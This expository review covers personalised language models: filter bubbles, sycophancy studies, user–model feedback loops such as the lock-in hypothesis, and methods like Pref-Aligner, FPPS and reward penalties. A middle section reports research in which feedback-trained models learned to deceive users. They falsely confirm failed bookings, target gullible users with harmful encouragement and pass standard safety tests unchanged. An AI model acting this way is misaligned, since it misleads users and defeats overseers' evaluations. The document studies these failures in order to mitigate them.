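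$$\text{filter bubble effect} = \frac{B}{W} \qquad \text{homogeneity} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{B^2 + W^2}}$$

Suppose $B$ falls from 4 to 3 while $W$ falls from 8 to 3. The filter bubble effect doubles from 0.5 to 1, and homogeneity roughly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.24. Each person sees much less variety, so people overlap less with those whose tastes differ, even though the whole population's choices have become more alike.

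Anwar and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users who each chose one item per round for 100 rounds. An item's value to a user rose with its quality and with how closely its genre matched the user's taste, but users could only estimate both. Algorithms that recommended items by how often people had chosen them, including those that gave more weight to similar users, pushed everyone towards the same popular items. These algorithms reduced the variance between users but barely changed the variance within each user's choices, so filter bubbles weakened and homogeneity increased.

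When the simulated users could see every item's true genre, with or without its quality, they stayed closer to their own tastes, and filter bubbles became stronger. This may be the better comparison for a personal model that has learned its user's taste very well. However, the simulation assumes that tastes never change and represents genre as a single number.

The ratio can also mislead. One algorithm that Anwar and colleagues designed gave users a wider range of items on average but still scored as a stronger filter bubble, because users' average choices moved further apart. $W$ alone is a better measure of whether a personal model shows its user a narrower range.

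Personal language models could easily produce both effects. Their outputs would tend to be alike because they share a base model, and training each one on a single person's feedback could then remove some of the remaining variety.

### Selecting posts compared with writing answers

Pappalardo and colleagues count generative AI as a kind of recommender because it also offers people something in response to what they want. But in their review of 144 articles, they list filter bubbles as an outcome for social media and online retail, but not for generative AI. Comparing generative AI with these other recommenders therefore relies mostly on reasoning about how the technologies differ.

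The danger of a filter bubble is greater with a language model than with a recommender, which can only show what somebody has already made. If few people share a user's view of a local planning dispute, the recommender soon runs out of posts that support it and has to show something else. A language model can write as many supporting arguments as the user wants, in the user's own vocabulary, even for a belief that hardly anyone else holds. It can also describe the same inflation figures differently to suit the user's politics, whereas a recommender can only choose a different article about inflation.

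Language models could also expose users to more views because they can write new text. A feed can show a conservative a friendly, well-argued case for a higher minimum wage only if someone has posted one. A language model can write one for that reader and include the case against it in the same answer. Whether a personal model does so depends partly on whether its user rewards such answers.

### Many sources compared with one voice

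Even a slanted feed includes some content from outside the user's political side. The median Facebook user got about half of their content from sources that didn't share their politics, and the slanted version of Liu and colleagues' site still offered one opposing video out of four. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that participants could guess a video's political leaning from the recommendation page better than chance, though much less well for some topics than for others.

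A chatbot usually gives one answer. If that answer leaves out a position, the user sees no opposing posts further down the screen and no channel name that suggests which way the answer leans. On a given question, a narrowed range of views is therefore harder to notice than in a feed, which makes it more dangerous.

A feed full of like-minded people may give the impression that everyone agrees, while an assistant's answer is plainly only one answer. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that their experiment had little effect on attitudes partly because social media is a small share of most people's information, and political posts are a small share of social media. Limited exposure would likewise protect someone who uses an assistant mainly for recipes and spreadsheets, but it would protect them much less if the assistant also summarised their news, answered their searches and drafted their messages.

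### Clicks compared with ratings

Most feeds learn from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent watching, whereas preference tuning learns from people's explicit choices between answers. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how much this difference matters. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated each post, including on whether they wanted to see more like it.

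The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger and more hostility to the other party than the chronological posts did. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall but liked its political posts less, so it was giving people political content that they said they didn't want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 users of X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, and similarly describe engagement as at best an indirect guide to the values people say they hold.

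Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other party. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, which may have included few polite posts from the other side, so a larger pool might give a better result.

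This is probably the most useful recommender result for personalisation training. It suggests that learning from ratings instead of clicks makes outrage less of a problem but doesn't stop the range of views from narrowing, and may make the narrowing worse. A model trained on explicit approval could be pleasant to use but rarely present opposing views.

Ratings are also much scarcer than clicks. A few dozen choices between answers can't tailor a model as precisely as thousands of clicks can tailor a feed, so the danger is smaller for now. Developers could make up for the shortage by also training on how long people keep talking or how often they return. The model would then learn from engagement, which would bring the same problems it has caused in feeds.

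### Short trials compared with years of use

The experiments on people lasted 23 minutes, ten days, seven weeks and three months, but a personal model might learn from its user for years. Small effects could add up over that time, or they could fade as people got used to the model. Nyhan and colleagues found that changing the feed had no more effect on new Facebook users than on people who had joined long before, but we can infer little from this about how years of use had already affected the long-time users.

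The danger of a filter bubble is larger for a model trained on one user's feedback than for a recommender that quickly adjusts to recent behaviour. YouTube's sidebar responded to a change in viewing within about 30 videos. A per-user adapter doesn't change until someone retrains it, so it could keep reflecting opinions its user has since dropped. Even if the developer keeps updating it, old ratings will still count unless the training gives them less weight.

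The results from X also suggest how to test personal models. If researchers recruited long-time users and switched their models off, they might find no effect and wrongly conclude that the models had never had one. A better test would start with new users, give half of them a model that learns from their feedback and the other half a shared one, and follow both groups for many months. The researchers could record how many defensible positions each model presents, and periodically ask users to explain the best argument against their own view.

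## What happens when the person and the model keep shaping each other

When a model trained on its user's feedback changes what the user believes, it also changes the ratings that will train it next. Small changes in opinion could therefore build up over years of use.

Suppose someone is 60% sure that a supplement prevents colds, and it doesn't.

1. They ask the model about it and get an encouraging answer.
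2. The answer raises their confidence to 70%.
3. They give a thumbs-down to a later answer that questions the supplement, though they would have accepted that answer before.
4. The developer tunes the model on the new rating, and its next answer is more encouraging still.

The same loop can also improve a model. If the first answer had convinced the user that the supplement doesn't work, they would have rated accurate answers more highly afterwards.

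The effect can level off. Suppose something makes the model 10 points more likely to endorse the supplement. This makes the user 5 points more confident in it, and the user's ratings then make the model another 5 points more likely to endorse it. If each round keeps having half the effect of the last, the total change in the model approaches 20 points. It would grow without limit only if each round had at least as much effect as the one before.

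Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately:

| Step | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| The model's answers change the person's beliefs | Experiments with several thousand people, most of them lasting one conversation |
| The changed beliefs change the person's ratings | No direct test |
| The ratings change the model | Training on simulated users, and a real product trained on pooled ratings |
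| The cycle repeats many times | Mathematical models, simulations and some ambiguous usage data |

A change in a person's beliefs probably changes their ratings, since people tend to prefer answers that match what they believe. But nobody appears to have tested this by having people rate the same answers before and after a chatbot shifted their beliefs.

### What models learn from thumbs-up ratings

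*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when developers train a model directly on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by language models, and the researchers tuned it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which resembles DPO but learns from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between two.

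The first experiments were set up so that every user would reward harmful answers in certain situations. The model mostly behaved well at the start, but it learned harmful habits within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks.

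Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the drug and theft conversations with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The 2% had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such descriptions as long as some other cue distinguished them from other users.

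The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to replace lying with the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking at all.

Standard tests would also have missed much of the problem. Even when all users rewarded harmful answers, training often did not change the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users did, the scores were the same as before training. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour remained, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the safeguard had worked.

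This is good evidence that optimising for ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but weak evidence about how often it would happen. The simulated users were much more consistent than people are. The training also used far more data than one person supplies, with 76,800 different opening situations just for the conversations about drugs, theft and similar topics. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, but these are all weak models by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models might resist such training better, or might be better at identifying which users to target.

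Williams and colleagues expect the effects to be worse with per-user adapters, though they didn't test any. A shared model has to learn which users reward harmful answers, while an adapter trained on one such user can give harmful answers without learning to tell users apart. It also gets no ratings from other people that would discourage those answers. For most users, however, separate adapters could be safer, because nobody else's bad ratings would affect their model.

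### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Less than six months later, a similar but milder problem appeared in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

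OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI suspects that each change may have contributed, and believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It gives no measurements that separate their effects, so the incident doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

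Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the results of its other tests looked good. The small group of users who tried the update also liked it, which was largely why OpenAI released it. Users' approval therefore misled the company both in training the model and in judging the result.

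OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems with behaviour, even when user trials go well. Its earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and describes plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice eventually disappoints the user, but it would help less when a false belief never causes the user any trouble, because they could stay satisfied with the model for years.

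In this incident, everyone's ratings trained one model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a great many people encountered the same fault at once and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Faults in separate personal models would be harder to spot. Because OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly, the incident also provides little evidence about later rounds of the loop, in which a model would learn from people it had already influenced.

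OpenAI's remedies included letting users choose between default personalities and adjust the model with real-time feedback. Personalisation makes sense for tone, since one default can't suit everybody. But the update went wrong because a signal of what users liked gained influence relative to other signals, and a user's own feedback could cause the same problem if nothing limits what it can change.

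### What agreeable chatbots do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 Americans in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. With some people the chatbot affirmed what they had done, about as often as leading commercial models do, and with the rest it disapproved. In the other two, people imagined being in a conflict where most readers had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a single affirming or disapproving reply.

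| Effect of affirming instead of disapproving answers (points on a seven-point scale) | Imagined conflict | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| How much people felt they were in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| How willing they were to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

These effects are large for one conversation, and they appear in what people wrote as well as in their ratings. When writing to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. The affirming answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they gave the user a narrower account of the conflict.

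The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took supposedly neutral answers as approval. So some of the difference may be because disapproving answers made people more apologetic, rather than because affirming ones made them more stubborn. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions, not whether they later made up with anyone.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies as well as the verdict. Whether a reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. The verdict had a much larger effect. This is some evidence that a model can safely adapt its tone to one person, provided that training for tone doesn't also change the verdict, as warmth training sometimes does.

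People rated the quality of the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher, trusted the affirming model more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Ratings like these would reward affirmation in the next round of training even if the user's beliefs hadn't changed, so the experiments don't show whether a change in belief adds to the preference for being affirmed.

In three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models, sycophantic chatbots also made people's political attitudes more extreme and made them overconfident (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Participants first stated how strongly they supported gun control, for example, and how certain they were. The researchers then assigned them at random to different conditions (Tech Policy Press, *What research says about AI sycophancy*). The researchers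 warn of people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI" (quoted in PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). That blindness matters for training because people can't mark a model down for a bias they don't notice.

Longer trials are rare. One of Ibrahim and colleagues' five studies on sycophantic AI and human relationships was a three-week experiment with a sample representative of the US population. They report that sycophantic AI changed how people approached those closest to them. This result concerns only the first step of the loop, in which the model affects the person.

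### When both sides can move

A model can also shift towards its user within a single conversation, without any training. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured shifts in both the participants and the model. The study gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side. For half of these participants, the prompt also included their age, personality, general opinions and initial view of the topic. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing case.

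| Group | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in the model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with a profile | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The figures are in points on a five-point scale and include movement in either direction. People changed their opinions slightly more after a debate than after reading the statement, but neither difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.48$ without a profile and $p = 0.34$ with one). The model changed its position much more than people did, usually by moving towards neutral rather than adopting the participant's view. Participants noticed that it had moved closer to them but underestimated how far.

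Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts in both people's and the model's views. The evidence is weak because they compared each chatbot group with the control group but did not compare the two chatbot groups with each other. Based on their reported averages and spreads, if the profile had no effect, the model's shift would still differ this much between the two chatbot groups about 10% of the time. The model was also told what position to start from, so some of its shift may have been a return to the view it would normally express.

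These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. People may hold firmer views on public controversies than on whether they treated a friend badly, and a chatbot that argues against someone influences them differently from one that takes their side. The debates suggest that a user may keep the same opinion while the model gradually stops opposing it. Measuring only changes in the user's opinion would then show no harm, even though the user had lost a source of disagreement.

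### Personal style with fixed facts

Personalised messages can also make people more accurate. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested this on 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a true or false political statement, on topics such as inflation and immigration. They could change their rating after seeing three responses, which all came from other participants in the control group. In the treatment group, one of the three came from a bot that used GPT-4o-mini.

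The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true. The bot retrieved relevant material from more than 70,000 news articles, summarised it and rewrote the summary in a style chosen for the reader. A separate program had predicted which news sources and kind of argument the reader would prefer. This is context personalisation, and the reader's opinion did not affect the bot's verdict.

People who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points towards the truth on the five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points in the control group. About 70% followed the bot at least once when they could pick whose responses to see next. The people they followed also had more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed, though this may be partly because the bots had already made the other participants more accurate.

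The experiment shows that a message can be tailored to its reader and still correct them. It doesn't show that the tailoring helped, because the control group had no bot, and a bot that gave everyone the same accurate message might have done just as well.

The facts need to stay fixed because the same persuasive message could support either verdict. If the bot had learned its verdicts from each reader's approval, it could have used their favourite news sources and preferred style of argument to defend their mistakes. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious bot with a similar design could spread misinformation. A well-meant personal model could do so accidentally if ratings changed the facts it states as well as its style.

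### The lock-in hypothesis

No published experiment appears to have followed real people and a model through many rounds of mutual influence and retraining, so the evidence that their influence on each other could keep growing comes mainly from mathematical models and simulations. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) simulated 300 conversations between a chatbot and a user with some degree of paranoia, using GPT-4o-mini for both roles. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational person can come to believe something false by talking to a sycophantic AI. Neither result shows how often these effects occur in real people.

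Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, apply the idea to a whole population. They propose that people and AI systems that learn from each other will eventually settle on false beliefs that are hard to change with new evidence.

The mathematical model has $N$ members, one AI and $N-1$ people, all estimating the same unknown number. In each round, every member makes a new measurement of that number with some random error. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI does the same with everyone's estimates. The weight $\lambda_2$ is how much a person trusts the AI's estimate, where 1 means as much as equally precise evidence of their own. The weight $\lambda_1$ is how much weight the AI gives each person's estimate.

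The trouble is that people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They count their own evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from their excess confidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone settles on a false value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Below this threshold, everyone reaches the truth. In the simplest case, with one person and one AI, each trip round the loop counts old evidence again, at $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ times the weight it had on the previous trip. If that product is 0.5, a measurement never counts as more than two measurements. If it is 1.2, a measurement counts as about 32 after ten trips, while a new one still counts once, so early errors outweigh whatever the person learns later.

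With 100 people, trust levels only slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But nobody has measured trust levels in real use, and they may change, since someone who catches the AI in a mistake will probably trust it less. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking, and abilities that an AI acquires independently of people, would counteract lock-in.

One simulation used 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, each holding an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy acted as an authority that summarised all the opinions and reported back to the group. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the opinion scale. Some convergence was almost guaranteed, because the researchers instructed the agents to consult the authority and told them how far to trust it. The move to an extreme is more surprising, but it could reflect this particular model's leanings.

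The real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over roughly a year and measured the variety of concepts, particularly moral, political and religious ones, in the users' messages. If the loop exists, that variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a new model version trained on more recent human data arrives.

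The results are mixed. On the main measure, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes, but at one of them only two of six measures showed a statistically significant drop. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found declines on all six measures after version changes, but only two were significant.

Even a clear drop could have other explanations. A new version may differ in tone or ability, which could change what people use it for. Someone who starts asking about fewer moral questions hasn't necessarily changed their mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites laboratory work by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which biases grew as people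 and AI systems repeatedly influenced each other. Qiu and colleagues object that such evidence comes from artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories.

All the WildChat users shared the same models, but Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user, $N-1$ is 1, so their formula requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ to exceed 1 for lock-in. That seems much less likely if the user's weight stays the same, but a personal model would presumably give its only user far more weight than a shared model gives each of its users. If a shared model gives 100 people a weight of 0.01 each and a personal model gives one person a weight of 1, lock-in happens in both cases if people trust the AI more than their own evidence.

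The error would usually be larger with the personal model, because it would lock in one person's early mistakes instead of the average of 100 people's. Different users would also end up wrong in different directions. In either case, if users' ratings can't change the model's factual answers, $\lambda_1$ is zero for factual questions, and the loop can't amplify a factual error however much people trust the model.

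## Methods for keeping facts fixed while style adapts

To stop a user's feedback from changing a model's factual answers, developers can have the model answer before it sees anything about the user, correct its internal state while it writes, change the reward it trains on, or limit which parts of the system the user's data can affect. For all of these methods, someone must first decide which claims count as facts. Some experiments on these methods personalised the model through its context rather than by training it, so their results apply only partly to personalisation training.

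### Answering first and restyling afterwards

Okite and colleagues' remedy, Pref-Aligner, uses two calls to a language model. The first call gets the question without the user's preferences and writes an ordinary answer. The second gets that answer and the preferences, and edits the answer only where the preferences require it.

Suppose a user who likes short answers asks what a coat cost before a 20% discount if it now costs 80 euros. A model with that preference in its prompt might skip the working, add 20% to 80 and wrongly answer "96 euros". With Pref-Aligner, the first call doesn't include the preference, so the model works through the problem. It recognizes that 80 euros is 80% of the old price and divides 80 by 0.8 to get 100. The second call then removes the working and leaves "100 euros".

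Okite and colleagues tested this on PERG, their set of multiple-choice questions with added preferences. They used only questions the model could answer correctly without a preference, and counted an error when the model either got the answer wrong or ignored the preference.

| Model | Error with the preference in the prompt | Error with Pref-Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 9.0% | 6.5% |
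| Mixtral-8x7B | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.6% | 6.8% |

The method reduced factual errors more than these totals show. For Llama3-70B, wrong answers alone fell from 5.6% to 1.1%. Subtracting them from the totals suggests that correct answers that ignored the preference rose from 3.4% to 5.4%. The method seems to have made the model more accurate but slightly less likely to follow the preference.

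Some of the gain may come from formatting. The test required models to name one of the lettered options, and they were less likely to do so with a preference in the prompt. Pref-Aligner's first call doesn't include the preference.

The main drawback is a second model call for each answer, which adds delay and expense. The method also hides only the user's preferences from the first call, so if the question says they are sure coughing stops heart attacks, the model may agree with them. The edit can also do harm, for example by deleting an important caveat because the user likes direct answers. Some answers should depend on the user. Someone with kidney disease may need different advice about a painkiller, which the model can't give in a first call without their medical history.

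The equivalent design for a model trained on one person's data would have a shared model write the answer and a per-user adapter rewrite it. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, built and tested the rewriting step. Three small language models paraphrased 487 paragraphs from one scientist's papers. Chakravorty then trained LoRA adapters for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. The adapter receives only a paragraph to rewrite and never has to answer a question.

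On 219 test paraphrases, the adapters were better at removing signs of AI editing while preserving content than at recovering the author's style. A classifier trained to recognise the author gave a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 that the author wrote the rewrites, which is close to chance, and measures such as sentence length and punctuation barely shifted towards the author's. The smallest model did about as well as the largest, so this kind of restyling could take little compute.

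The study had one user and measured content by overall similarity of meaning, a score that can stay high when a rewrite drops a "not" or changes a number. The training could also encourage invention, because when a paraphrase has lost a detail from the original, the adapter learns to supply a detail that isn't in its input. A developer using this design would want a separate check that the rewrite makes the same claims as the shared model's answer.

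### Correcting the model while it writes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers called its state. FPPS, the remedy that Sun and colleagues published with PFQABench, changes the state at one layer in three steps.

1. It finds the layer that the user's history disturbs most. Sun and colleagues ran questions with and without the history, and measured at each layer how much the history changed the model's probability of giving the correct answer. They chose a late layer in all three models they tested.
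2. It estimates the risk to facts. A small classifier reads the state at that layer and outputs $\hat p$, the estimated probability that the history is distorting a factual answer. Its training examples were questions that the history had made the model get wrong and questions that only the history had let it get right.
3. It adjusts the state according to the risk.

Let $h'$ be the state with the history, and $v_u$ the difference that the history makes. The hard version removes this difference whenever the risk reaches a threshold $\tau$:

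$$\tilde h = h' - v_u \quad \text{if } \hat p \ge \tau, \qquad \tilde h = h' \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The soft version never removes the history completely. It uses a direction $s$, which points from the average state on correctly answered personal questions to the average state on correctly answered factual ones:

$$\tilde h = h' + \gamma(\hat p - 0.5)\,s$$

The soft adjustment moves the state towards factual answering when the risk is above 0.5 and towards using the history when it is below 0.5. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The mixed version removes the history when the risk reaches the threshold and applies the soft adjustment otherwise.

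The table averages the scores over three models and four ways of supplying the history.

| Version | Factual questions right | Questions that need the history right |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.3% | 36.0% |
| Soft | 28.7% | 36.0% |
| Hard | 79.4% | 30.6% |
| Mixed | 78.9% | 34.7% |

Removing the history accounts for nearly all the improvement in factual accuracy, while the soft adjustment limits how much answers to personal questions worsen. In the simulation where small models learned from larger ones, the mixed version recovered about 7 of the 10.5 points that the small models had lost when the larger models were personalised.

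It is less clear whether FPPS detects when facts are at risk. All the harmful examples used to train the classifier were general-knowledge questions from one source, and all the helpful ones were questions about the user from another. The classifier could therefore do well just by recognising the type of question. Sun and colleagues showed that it beats a random classifier, but a better comparison would be a simple filter that withholds the history whenever the question is factual.

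The distinction matters for questions that need both kinds of knowledge, but the benchmark doesn't include any. If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their current medication, answering requires a medical fact and the name of the medication, and hard removal would take away the name.

FPPS also requires access to the model's internal states, so only someone who controls the model can use it. Removing the history's effect appears to require processing each question twice, once with the history and once without. The best threshold ranged from 0.05 to 0.69 depending on the model and how it received the history, so a developer would need to retune it for each system.

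Sun and colleagues tested only user histories placed in the prompt. For a per-user adapter, a developer could calculate $v_u$ by running the model with the adapter on and off. But subtracting $v_u$ would be close to switching the adapter off for that question, and switching it off is simpler.

### Penalising agreement in the reward

The methods so far leave the model's training alone. Shapira and colleagues instead change the reward, so that training doesn't make the model more sycophantic in the first place. When the user has expressed a false belief, their corrected reward is

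$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$$

As before, $A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting answers, and a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual.

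In the earlier worked example, a user's reward favoured agreement by one point, and training raised the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 54%. The formula gives a penalty of one point, which cancels the preference and keeps the rate at 30%. It would also keep the rate at 30% under stronger optimisation, which had raised it to 90% without the penalty. The penalty therefore stops training from making the model more sycophantic, but doesn't reduce the sycophancy it started with.

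Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, their corrected model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They have not tested the correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy, but that experiment selected the best of several answers and did not use this minimal penalty.

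The formula requires a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty keeps agreement from increasing on average, but agreement could still increase on some prompts. Averaging across users with personal models would be especially risky. In the worked example, personal training lowered the average rate of agreement but raised the rate for three of the ten users, so a rule based only on the average would impose no penalty. A developer would need to calculate $\lambda$ separately for each user.

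The penalty also depends on knowing which beliefs are false and on detecting when an answer endorses them. Endorsement can be subtle, as when a model tells someone that their theory "raises important questions". If the detector misses such phrases, training will favour them, because they please the user without incurring the penalty. The penalty doesn't apply when the user gives no hint of an opinion, so a model that has learned from someone's ratings to say that muscle turns into fat could still say so in reply to a neutral question.

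### Mixing the user's reward with a shared one

A simpler safeguard adds a shared reward to the personal one:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{user}}(x,y) + w\,r_{\text{shared}}(x,y)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the shared judgement counts. If the user's reward favours agreement by one point and the average reward of the pool of ten users favours correction by 0.4, then with $w = 1$ the combined reward still favours agreement by 0.6. The model's rate of agreement rises from 30% to 44%, compared with 54% without the pool. Keeping it at 30% would take a weight of 2.5, but the model would then follow the pool's preferences in tone and length more than the user's, which defeats the purpose of personalising it.

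The shared term works better if it scores only accuracy. Deducting one point for each false claim would cancel this user's preference for agreement without affecting style. But because the scores are added, an answer the user finds charming enough could still offset the deduction. A stricter rule would discard any answer that fails a fact check, then rank the rest by the user's reward. Both methods need a reliable fact checker, and the second could reject every answer if the checker is too strict.

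A mixture of rewards can fail when one weakens another. OpenAI believes this happened in its GPT-4o update, when changes including a new reward based on users' ratings weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. A shared reward can also be wrong. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested sometimes favoured agreement with the user's error, and in those cases using one as the shared reward would make sycophancy worse.

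### Keeping the personal model close to the shared one

Standard preference tuning uses a KL penalty to limit how far a model drifts from its starting model. If the starting model is the shared one, this penalty already keeps the personal model close to it. This method requires no fact checker, but it preserves the shared model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

Changing a model's factual answer can take much less drift than changing its style. Raising the probability of a false answer from 2% to 98% adds only about 3.7 to the KL divergence. In Deng's experiment on short-story writers, the adapters raised the probability of each piece of an author's text by about 60%, which corresponds to roughly 0.47 per piece, or 47 over a passage of 100 pieces. The comparison is rough, because Deng measured how well the adapters fitted the author's text, not their KL divergence. But it suggests that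 a penalty weak enough to allow a new style may do little to stop a factual answer from changing. A more targeted penalty would apply only to drift on a set of factual questions, including some in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

Deng also tested a KL penalty on adapters trained for 50 real users of a product-review dataset, which is the closest available test of anchoring on weights tuned to one person. The adapters originally failed to predict users' star ratings. With the penalty, they predicted 99.5% correctly, but making the adapters smaller instead gave 100%. A second test checked whether the adapters could tell present information from absent information. They scored 41% originally, 65.5% with the penalty, and 61% to 64.5% with seven other changes to the training. With only 50 users, the differences between the penalty and the alternatives are too small to show that the penalty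 was better.

The near-perfect rating scores are also hard to believe. On ratings from the same benchmark, the best method in Sui and colleagues' comparison was still off by 0.15 stars on average. When Deng repeated the anchored training on a different model, Mistral-7B, that model predicted only 74% of ratings correctly.

Another kind of anchor protects the particular weights that matter most for what the model already does. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, call theirs LaLoRA. Before training, it runs a few general questions through the model and measures how sensitive the answers are to each adapter weight. It then trains the adapter with the loss

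$$L_{\text{new task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^0)^2$$

where $w_i^0$ is the weight's starting value and $F_i$ its sensitivity. Training can move unimportant weights freely but pays heavily for moving important ones. Here $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the protection.

Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems and tested whether it kept its common-sense and science reasoning.

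| Method | General questions right | Mathematics problems right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, set to preserve old abilities | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, set to favour new learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty on all weights, set to preserve | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal penalty on all weights, set to favour learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |

With the strong setting, LaLoRA kept four more points of general accuracy than ordinary LoRA and scored 0.8 points lower in mathematics, a difference well within the variation between training runs. An equal penalty on all weights preserved slightly more general accuracy but lowered the mathematics score by over six points. With the gentler setting, measuring sensitivity made little difference.

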